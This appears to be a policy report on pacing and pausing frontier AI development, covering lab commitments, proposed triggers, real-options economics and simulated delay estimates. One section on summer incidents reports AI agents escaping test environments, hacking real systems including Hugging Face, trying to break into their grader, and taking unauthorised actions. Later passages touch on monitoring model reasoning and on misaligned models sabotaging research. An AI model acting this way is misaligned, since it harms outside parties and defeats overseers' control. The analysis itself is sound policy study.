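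Neither promise to delay applies if Anthropic is level with a competitor whose safety measures are weak, which is the case that matters most in a race. Both also require clear or strong evidence about other companies, so neither binds Anthropic when that evidence is uncertain. The first may seldom apply for long, since by Amodei's own account American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also states that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, but that leaves the decision to its discretion. In the promises' favour, Fudenberg and Koh's models show that developers can sustain restraint if each restrains itself on condition that the others do, as long as they can see what the others are doing.

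The trigger for the first two promises is hard to observe. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It also counts if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. If computing and better methods together normally produce a 9-fold gain in a year, doubling the rate would produce a gain of about 81-fold. Anthropic rewrote this definition in April and again in July 2026, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize."

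In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation. This is roughly what the threshold is meant to detect. But his statement is too general to establish that progress has doubled, so readers can't tell from it whether the promises apply.

Some parts of the policy don't depend on competitors. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other developers already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, must both approve. The board can change the policy in consultation with the Trust, and Anthropic only has to publish a change by the day it takes effect. Kydland and Prescott's delay would be simple to add. Any weakening of a trigger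 would take effect only after the next training run, so Anthropic could still learn from experience but couldn't relax a trigger for a model about to meet it.

Other developers' frameworks also contain halting clauses. In its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI committed to halt further development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's original *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) provided for pausing deployment or development if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, but it allowed additional precautions instead. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) called for stopping development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta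 couldn't reduce the risk. In all of these frameworks, the developer judges whether its own model has met the condition. OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra also showed that a Critical rating does not necessarily prevent a release.

### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives a later count of 1,224 signatures and stresses that they asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. In this report's terms, they wanted the government to acquire an option. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that starting with domestic rules may be good.

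Critics quickly accused the signers of making empty gestures, being naive about China and trying to shape regulation in their companies' favour. They also asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop itself, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). That last objection is strong if companies are in a coordination game, where a credible public promise might be enough, but weak if they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

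Incidents over the summer made the issue more urgent. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, recounts that models from several companies escaped their test environments and some broke into real systems. In the incident that most worried Amodei, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the program that graded them. By early September, Anthropic had become the second of the leading developers to reveal a temporary pause in some of its training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the pause lasted several weeks and followed two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September.

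Amodei proposed three steps that month. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies and democratic governments would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, those governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second would need government support because some forms of coordination between companies face legal obstacles.

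Amodei also favours slowing down now, though he thinks it made little sense in 2023. His reason is that researchers can now learn more by waiting. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later models. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of information about what can go wrong, and thinks another year or two of research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

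### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the full passage, in which he gives two main purposes for the delay: to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment with its developer's aims. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei would extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as Johnson quotes him.

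Anthropic thus chose the standard shortly before applying it. It delayed at its own discretion rather than because of a trigger fixed in advance, which shows that a developer can stop without a binding promise. The condition for resuming is also that the company itself is satisfied, which outsiders can't check unless the embedded evaluators report on it.

A pause costs Anthropic more if competitors release better models in the meantime. In the good case of the $5 billion example, postponing the profit by six weeks costs about $0.05 billion at a discount rate of 10%. If better models from competitors reduce the run's value by 39% a year, the $10 billion return shrinks by about $0.56 billion in the same six weeks. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in such a close race.

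A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had merely finished one round of pretraining and would now use its computers for post-training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a pretence, and a third said that Anthropic would lose trust for very little gain. A fourth pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. If Anthropic did use the computers for other work, it gave up less by delaying, so the delay is weaker evidence of its willingness to make sacrifices, though the safety work done in that time would be just as useful.

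As a trial, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, which then do the same. For legislation, Amodei recommends an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to the pressure on developers to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors.

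Even a short wait can help if it produces useful information. AISI took four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest cyber range, so a 14-day wait leaves time for similar tests before the model begins to influence its successors, but little time to fix a serious problem. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the waiting period, if Anthropic maintains it, would delay dangerous capabilities more than the six-week postponement of pretraining would, because other research continues during that postponement.

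### Choosing a trigger

A trigger should be visible to outsiders, hard to game and early enough to prevent the harm. It also needs a matching condition for resuming. In an earlier scheme, *Coordinated Pausing*, developers resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions: developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, let a single auditor test all their models and all pause if any model fails, or are legally required to pause. With a single auditor, no company has to pause before the others.

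The 2026 debate has been mainly about five kinds of rule:

- A capability threshold stops work when a model can do something dangerous.
- A safety case is an argument that a model is safe, and work stops if auditors reject it.
- A waiting period bars a developer from using a new model for AI research for a fixed time.
- A limit on research computing caps the computing power that a developer may spend on improving its models.
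- A perplexity limit stops a developer from training a model that predicts text better than a set level.

| Rule | Can outsiders observe it? | How might a developer game it? | Is it early enough? | What lets work resume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Partly, from published tests | Choose easier tests or redefine the threshold | Only if the ability appears gradually | Better safeguards, if somebody has defined them |
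| Safety case | Only with full access for auditors | Seek lenient auditors | Too late if it applies only to deployment | Auditors accept the argument |
| Waiting period | Only from inside the company | Describe a new model as a minor improvement | Yes, for use in AI research | The period ends |
| Limit on research computing | Partly, from chips and power use | Label research as customer service | Yes | Nothing, unless the rule adds a condition |
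| Perplexity limit | Yes, if outsiders run the test | Improve the model after pretraining | Before post-training, but not before pretraining | A stated advance in monitoring |

A waiting period and a limit on research computing don't depend on any finding of danger, so they are closer to pacing than to a conditional pause. A government could still tighten or lift either in response to evidence.

### The dispute over safety cases

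In his November essay, Amodei discussed two ways to slow AI development. Governments could limit the computing power used for AI research, or they could block the training and deployment of new models that lack matching safeguards. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to both but prefers the second because it gives developers a reason to build safer technology. Under that policy, a company that solves the safety problem sooner can proceed sooner, which a fixed limit on computing power would not allow.

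The AI Futures Project makes the opposite case in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026). Westover considers a rule under which, before deploying a model, a company must convince outside auditors that the model won't cause harm or escape control, and must halt development if they aren't convinced. Westover argues that even if the auditors were infallible, the rule would overlook dangers that don't come from deployment, such as a foreign government stealing the company's methods. It might also stop development too late, because it would require a halt only once danger was close. And since the rule would penalise deployment, companies might keep their strongest models to themselves, leaving the public unaware of what AI can do.

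Real auditors would do worse. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while companies pressed them to approve, so Westover expects them to approve dangerous models. Westover also worries, though less, that the rule could treat companies unequally, or pause progress for so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first. An unclear standard can lead auditors to approve too easily or to pause for too long, depending on who they are. Anthropic's admission that it often couldn't tell whether its models had crossed a threshold supports this part of the argument.

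Westover prefers limits that don't require anyone to judge a particular model. Companies might have to wait six months before using new models for AI research, or limit research computing to a tenth of its level at the end of 2026, or to zero. During that time, researchers would develop a science of risk assessment, and governments would seek an international ban that would last until somebody knew how to build powerful AI safely. Koh and Sanguanmoo offer some theoretical support for this approach, finding that a cap on the speed of scaling gives the best guaranteed result when a regulator knows less than the developer. Rivals also have more reason to believe a company that visibly slows down now than one that promises to stop later, because the promise requires no sacrifice until the time comes.

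Fixed limits apply to every new model, however safe it is, so if few models are dangerous, most of the delay is wasted (last row of the promise table). Westover accepts this drawback, citing the summer's incidents and companies' poor security as evidence that full speed is already unsafe. Someone who thinks the danger begins only with much stronger models will find safety cases more attractive.

Developers could also work around fixed limits. Amodei's waiting period covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could make many small improvements and use each one immediately. A limit on computing restricts developers less as methods improve. If software improvements triple effective computing each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer held to a tenth of its research computing would return to its original effective level in about two years. It would probably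 take longer, because the limit would slow those improvements.

### Perplexity limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as another measure on 22 November. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in AI comes mainly from training models to predict text better, so developers should use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. OpenAI measures perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. The typical probability a model gave the correct next token therefore rose from about 37% to 47%.

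Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in full. The proposal includes a condition for resuming training, which many other pause proposals lack, but somebody would still have to decide whether the new monitoring method was good enough.

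The limit could become relevant soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, finds that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the slower rate and less than five months at the faster one.

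On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed two principles in *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that there should be limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, which would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, and they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control over humanity's future.

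They also report that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but they name no outside body to verify the limits. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That goes too far, because a limit that can be raised later still restrains a developer until then. The criticism would be right if each developer could decide when to raise its own limit.

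Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss leaves out whatever a model gains after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path."

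Evidence from open-weight models gives some support to the first objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the same pattern holds for the leading companies.

Developers' scores are also hard to compare. Kaplan notes that each company tests on its own code, and Davidmanheim adds that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a line of code, so that −ln p for the whole line is 9.9. If one model divides the line into 10 tokens and the other into 13, their losses per token are 0.99 and 0.76. That difference is as large as OpenAI's improvement from GPT-3.5 to the models that began solving open problems. Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, so a shared limit on perplexity per token would stop it sooner than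 an equally capable rival.

Testers could largely remove this problem by measuring loss per character on the same text, if no developer had trained on it. Each developer could also set a limit on its own scale, but then nobody would know whether the limits were equally strict. Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" could also cover tests of the finished model. These would address Kaplan's point about post-training but bring back the ambiguity of capability thresholds.

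A limit on loss still has an advantage over a limit on computing power. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a METR employee argues that it is better than a limit on computing power alone because much of AI's recent contribution to research has come from using that power more efficiently. More efficient training lowers a model's loss, so it counts towards a limit on loss, but it lets a developer achieve more under a limit on computing power.

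### Is pausing infeasible, or slowing inadequate?

Amodei supports pacing AI development but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This amounts to a conditional pause triggered by the company's own belief, which outsiders can't observe and commercial pressure could distort.

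A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone, arguing that stopping is a bad bet if AI has an 80% chance of turning out well with a careful developer in the lead and only 60% with another. The percentages are illustrative, and the argument depends on the others continuing regardless, as players do in Tan's model. If a joint stop had a 95% chance of ending well, stopping first would be better as long as it had more than about a 57% chance of persuading the others to stop too. Much of the disagreement is about that probability, which no source measures.

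Amodei's alternative is a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company leads others to copy its practices. As evidence, he says that other companies become much more interested in a responsible practice when recruits tell them it is why they chose Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic's success also draws others into the race to superintelligence, and that the safety standards they copy are still far too low.

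Lifland objects that slowing down in the United States alone can't provide enough time. He welcomes Amodei's waiting period but would make it longer than 60 to 90 days, and he thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The United States doesn't have a lead that long. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the wait delayed every new generation of American models by a full 90 days, two generations would use up a six-month lead and four would use up a one-year lead.

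The lead might last longer in practice, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. Westover also argues that much Chinese progress depends on American progress, so slowing American progress would partly slow China's. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

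## What has been measured about option values and delays

Economists have tested real-options theory mostly in mining, oil, gas and property, where prices are public and firms make similar decisions many times. Some tests compare market prices with option values, while others compare the timing of firms' decisions with the theory's predictions. There is less evidence on AI. Share prices give some idea of what investors expect a slowdown to cost, and forecasters have simulated how long various restrictions would delay dangerous capabilities.

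### What buyers pay for the right to wait

Paddock, Siegel and Smith (1988) built an option-pricing model of offshore oil leases and compared its values with companies' actual bids, as Moel and Tufano (1999) recount in *When are real options exercised?*. Bids are an imperfect test of the model because each company bids on its own estimate of how much oil is there. A gap between the model's value and a bid may therefore come from different estimates of the oil rather than from the value of waiting.

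Laura Quigg's *Empirical Testing of Real Option-Pricing Models* (1993) used a larger sample of about 2,700 land sales in Seattle. Quigg estimated what each plot was worth with and without the freedom to wait before building, and compared the results with sale prices. The option model helped to explain prices, and the right to wait accounted for 6% of a plot's modelled value on average. The value of waiting is a much larger share of the project's total value in the $5 billion example, at 49%, because a year's delay there removes all the uncertainty and costs little.

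Investors also seem to value flexibility when they price whole companies. Moel and Tufano cite work by Berger, Ofek and Swary (1996) finding that share prices reflect a firm's option to abandon projects. They also cite Tufano's earlier finding that models that ignore flexibility overestimate how much the value of small, high-cost gold mines changes with the gold price. Owners can close such mines when gold is cheap, which limits their losses.

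### When firms use their options

Market prices can include an option value even if managers use the option badly, so economists also study when managers use it. Moel and Tufano (2002) followed 285 developed gold mines in North America from 1988 to 1997. They estimated how the chance that a mine was open depended on market conditions and on the mine's costs and reserves. Of these mines, 213 closed at least once, and 26 of those reopened. Many closed because of exhausted reserves, floods or strikes, so they focused their tests on the 86 closings and 10 reopenings that owners chose for economic reasons.

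Because closing and reopening a mine both cost money, an owner should keep an open mine running through a moderate fall in the gold price and a closed one shut through a moderate recovery. For example, a mine might close when gold falls below $300 an ounce but reopen only when the price rises above $400. Between those prices, the mine stays as it is, which economists call hysteresis. More volatile prices should widen the gap, because the owner has more reason to see whether a change lasts before paying to close or reopen.

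The mines largely behaved this way. Moel and Tufano found strong hysteresis, and the gold price, its volatility, interest rates, costs and reserves all affected whether a mine was open. The volatility effect is the most useful result, because managers who only recalculated net present value every year would ignore volatility. However, closures also depended on the profits of the owner's other mines and businesses, which the theory leaves out. The theory is hard to refute with such data, since any unexplained reluctance to close a mine looks the same as a high cost of closing it.

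Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, studied the timing of oil drilling in Texas fields with a single operator, where no rival could drain the same oil first. He used a model of firms' investment decisions to calculate how much they should respond when the oil price becomes harder to predict. The size of firms' actual response was consistent with the model's optimum, and failing to respond would have been expensive. Volatility inferred from the prices of options on oil futures explained firms' decisions better than volatility calculated from past oil prices, which suggests that firms were looking ahead.

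Bloom, Bond and Van Reenen (2007), in *Uncertainty and Investment Dynamics*, studied a wider range of businesses, using data on 672 British manufacturers. They tested how strongly firms' investment responded to changes in demand at different levels of uncertainty, which they measured from share prices. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of uncertainty typically halved the first-year response. This is again a test of behaviour rather than prices, and it shows that uncertainty makes firms slower to react to good news as well as bad.

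Uncertainty lowered the copper price at which many new mines went ahead, so it does not always delay investment. Bar-Ilan and Strange's model allows for this effect when construction takes a long time.

Firms also watch their peers when deciding whether to invest. Decaire, Gilje and Taillard (2020), in *Real Option Exercise*, studied natural gas projects and found that other firms' decisions to go ahead explained a firm's own decision just as well as volatility did. They used local differences in peers' projects to separate this influence from conditions that affected all firms. *Strategic Learning and Corporate Investment* uses 8,725 drilling options to study how firms wait to learn from their peers. It covers places where firms already hold the drilling rights and have drilled a first well, so one firm's drilling affects another's prospects only by revealing information.

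Few firms seem to use option formulas routinely. Graham and Harvey surveyed 392 chief financial officers for *The Theory and Practice of Corporate Finance* (2001), and about a quarter said they always or almost always used real options to evaluate projects, compared with about three-quarters for net present value. Davison and Lawryshyn also describe discounted cash flow, the basis of net present value, as the typical method in industry. This is consistent with the tests of timing, because a manager who delays drilling when the oil price looks unsettled may do roughly what the theory recommends without calculating an option value.

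### What carries over from mines and oil fields

The finding on hysteresis probably applies to AI. Uncertainty discourages a mine owner from closing an open mine as well as from opening a closed one, so it doesn't simply make firms cautious. By the same logic, a developer in the middle of a training run has a commercial reason to continue when evidence about the model is unclear. A safety rule that relies on the developer's own reading of that evidence has to work against this incentive.

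Peer effects may be stronger in AI than in gas drilling. A gas company learns from a neighbour's well without losing customers to it, whereas an AI developer learns from a rival's successful model but also loses business to it. A developer may therefore want to watch others go first but stand to lose too much business by waiting. The link between mine closures and an owner's other businesses may also apply to AI. Google has large profits outside AI and Anthropic does not, so they could respond differently to the same bad result, though the evidence from gold mines doesn't show which would be more willing to stop.

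The size of these effects is much less likely to carry over to AI training. Miners and drillers know roughly how their technology works and can look up the price of what they sell. The price of gold also doesn't depend on whether one mine closes, whereas a leading developer's pause could change what its rivals do. These tests concern private profit, so they provide no evidence on whether firms would wait to protect other people.

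The low number of reopened gold mines is also weak evidence that AI pauses would become permanent. Many of the closings happened in 1997, the last year of the data, so those mines had little time to reopen.

### What it would take to value a frontier run

Applications of option theory to AI have mostly been analogies. Tewari and Tan use illustrative numbers, and Buhai's predictions about patches and pivots are untested. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes investors who expand in steps and check the returns, but doesn't calculate what their right to stop is worth. A developer may have made such an estimate privately. An outsider would need to know:

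- how much profit the run would add to what the developer's existing models earn
- how much that figure could change in a year, and how much of the change the developer would learn about without starting the run
- how quickly the run would lose value during a delay
- what the chips would earn in their next best use
- how likely a rival is to act first, and how many customers it would take
- what result would make the developer cancel the run

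To find the value to society, the analyst would also need the size and probability of any harm to outsiders and how fast research reduces it. Anthropic's filings give some of the costs, such as its minimum payments for cloud computing, but the other inputs are harder to find.

### How share prices reacted to calls to slow down

Amodei published his first call for pacing on Saturday 12 September 2026, and Altman and Elon Musk supported it. Chip stocks fell on Monday. Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, lost 3.36%, or $176.6 billion of its market value (第一财经, *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元*, 2026). ASML, which makes machines for chip factories, fell 7.25%, while the Nasdaq index fell 0.56%. Micron and Sandisk, which make memory chips, fell about 5% (The News International, *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown*, 2026). In Japan, SoftBank,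 one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10% (凤凰网科技, *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌*, 2026).

Among the companies that buy the chips, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet had slipped before US trading began, but Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reported that Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet then rose. Roytburg argues that investors had begun to separate companies that need AI spending to keep growing from those that could profit by cutting it. If so, investors may believe that the big buyers spend partly to keep up with each other and would be better off if all of them spent less, which would fit the prisoner's dilemma version of the AI race.

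Nvidia's loss doesn't measure the cost of a slowdown to society, because its customers would save part of what it would lose in sales. The whole fall is also hard to attribute to one essay. 第一财经 reports that the shares fell 8.32% over five trading days, so they had already lost about 5% before that Monday. The same debate may have caused part of the earlier fall, since an Anthropic researcher had resigned the week before with a public warning about extinction. By comparison, Nvidia had gained $441.5 billion in a day in late August after forecasting revenue growth of about 70%.

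Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading when it announced its six-week delay on 30 November, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster. But the announcement proposed laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals too, and investors may have welcomed those. The shares were also volatile, and had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before. A price movement over a few hours can't measure what the delay alone will cost.

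### The model behind the delay estimates

The most detailed estimates of what a slowdown would achieve come from the AI Futures Project's simulations. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes three stages:

1. AI becomes able to do all of a developer's coding. The model predicts when by extending the trend in METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete, and adjusting it for changes in computing, staff and AI's own help with research.
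2. AI gains the "research taste" of the best human researchers, meaning their skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. At the end of this stage it can do all AI research without people.
3. AI improves itself. Progress speeds up if AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Otherwise it may fizzle out until more computing arrives.

The forecasters run the model many times with different settings and report the median result. They base only some of the settings on data and call the rest "intuitive guesses". The model doesn't treat shortages of training data separately, and it leaves out the automation of chip production. It also converts skill at AI research into general ability only roughly, so its estimates for full automation of AI research deserve more trust than those for white-collar work in general.

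Its forecasts have changed a lot. The December 2025 version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the forecasters' previous model had, mainly because of changes in their method rather than new evidence. In late 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's help alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that had been less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model.

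They now expect AI to be able to do all AI research sometime in 2027. Keeping only the simulations that matched the new estimate gave a median date of February 2027, while simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

A delay estimate is the difference between two runs of the same simulation, so some errors in the dates may cancel. But an error about how much AI contributes to research wouldn't. If the newest models speed up research more than the simulation assumes, a rule against using them for two months would delay progress by more than estimated.

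### How much each measure would delay AI

Lifland used the model to estimate the effects of the measures in Amodei's November essay. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate when AI would reach superintelligence. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimated the effect of limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing power starting in January 2027. The table gives the results.

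| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day wait before using new models in AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
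| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| The same | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to pretraining while research continues | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 15% limit on computing for capabilities research | The period of rapid AI self-improvement | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. His estimate for the 60-to-90-day wait assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models, so it would probably delay progress by less. Gould and Bostock's results are broadly consistent with Lifland's, but they aren't independent evidence because they come from the same model.

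If a developer must wait before using each new model in research, each wait delays it by less than the full waiting period, because it can keep working with the older model. Suppose each of three new models takes six months of research with today's AI, four months with the help of the first new model, and two months with the help of the second. Without waits, the developer finishes all three in 12 months. With a two-month wait before using each new model, the second takes 4.7 months and the third takes 3, so the total is 13.7 months, a delay of 1.7 months. If all research stopped during the two waits, the delay would be 4 months.

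In this example, the second wait sets research back more than the first because each new model speeds up research by more than the last, so a waiting period delays later milestones by longer. A limit on research computing starts to slow progress immediately. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would therefore ideally combine the two, though they think computing limits alone are about as good as waiting periods alone, or slightly better. In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested a much longer lag, under which companies could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress and also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage the research used to build its successor.

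### Why a tenfold cut doesn't slow progress tenfold

Westover suggested limiting research computing to a tenth of its level at the end of 2026. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a tenfold cut would make AI progress about 6 times slower, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. It assumes that the developer cuts computing for experiments, AI researchers and final training runs in equal proportion.

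Let a measure how strongly research depends on computing, so that a tenfold cut divides research effort by 10^a. Let b measure how quickly software improvements get harder to find. Solving the post's equations gives

slowdown = 10^((a + b)/(1 + b)).

If a developer has a tenth of the computing, its research effort falls by a factor of 10^a, where a measures how much progress depends on computing for experiments. Progress slows by the same factor if software improvements don't get harder to find (b = 0). If they get harder very quickly, it slows by nearly a factor of ten, because a developer with less computing needs better software to reach the same capability and so has to make discoveries that a better-equipped rival could do without. With a = 0.5 and b = 1.25, for example, progress is 6 times slower. The main uncertainty is how fast software is improving now. The estimate of a came from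 a poll of AI researchers.

This helps to explain Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research, so limiting that share to 15% cuts it by a factor of 4.3. If a tenfold cut slows progress by a factor of 6, a 4.3-fold cut slows it by a factor of about 3.1. Six months of self-improvement would then take about 19 months, a delay of roughly a year. At the low and high ends of the 80% range for the slowdown, the delay would be about 7 and 16 months.

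*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different model and also finds that computing power matters a great deal. In its model, if computing power grows half as fast, so does the length of the tasks that AI can complete, so that it doubles every twelve months, for example, instead of every six. But the model rules out the AI Futures Project's main worry, that AI could keep speeding up its own progress without more computing power.

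### What delaying one run preserves

The six-week delay to pretraining has a very small modelled effect because the developer keeps looking for better methods in the meantime. It can also keep improving its existing models through post-training. When pretraining starts, the new model benefits from everything the developer has learned, which makes up for most of the lost time.

In real-options terms, delaying one step is valuable only if it also delays an irreversible outcome while information arrives. For example, if the irreversible outcome is an AI that can do all AI research, postponing one training run preserves little of society's option to stop when research continues on other routes to that AI.

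Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. One cause may be that the AI Futures Model multiplies all the computing a developer has ever used for training by the quality of its current software, as if a new method also improved training that had already finished. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* points out that this understates how much a halt in training sets a developer back, because the developer has to use more computing for training to benefit from a new method.

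The figure also leaves out Anthropic's main goal. Six weeks may be long enough to fix a weakness in the security of the new model's weights, and no one can steal the weights before the model exists. That benefit doesn't depend on whether the industry as a whole reaches dangerous capabilities later.

A limit on perplexity has a similar weakness if research continues. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn that developers would accumulate better methods without using them. A company that broke the limit, or was released from it, could quickly return to near its original path, and a rival could steal the unused methods. Similarly, a limit on research computing leaves chips that a company can switch back to research, and a waiting period leaves finished models ready for use.

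Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit. The later jump makes the limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time does good, and developers could avoid some of the jump by lifting the limit gradually. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research into pretraining methods as well.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause that ends before the critical period may add no time to that period, and could even shorten it. It favours limits that the authorities can tighten or loosen as they learn more. Grace argues that early practice makes later pauses easier, which is a reason to pause earlier, but the simulations don't include that effect.

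### What extra time is worth

Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals in their current form wouldn't provide the extra year or two that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Larsen and Dean call even the one-year delay from their own proposal "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the year to set up longer-lasting controls. These are judgements rather than measurements of how quickly safety research works.

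The table shows the risk of catastrophe that remains after each modelled delay, and how much that risk depends on that speed. It starts from an illustrative 10% risk and uses Bostrom's assumption of steady safety progress.

| Delay | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days | 9.99% | 9.95% | 9.84% |
| 2 weeks | 9.96% | 9.74% | 9.15% |
| 2 months | 9.83% | 8.91% | 6.81% |
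| 1 year | 9.00% | 5.00% | 1.00% |

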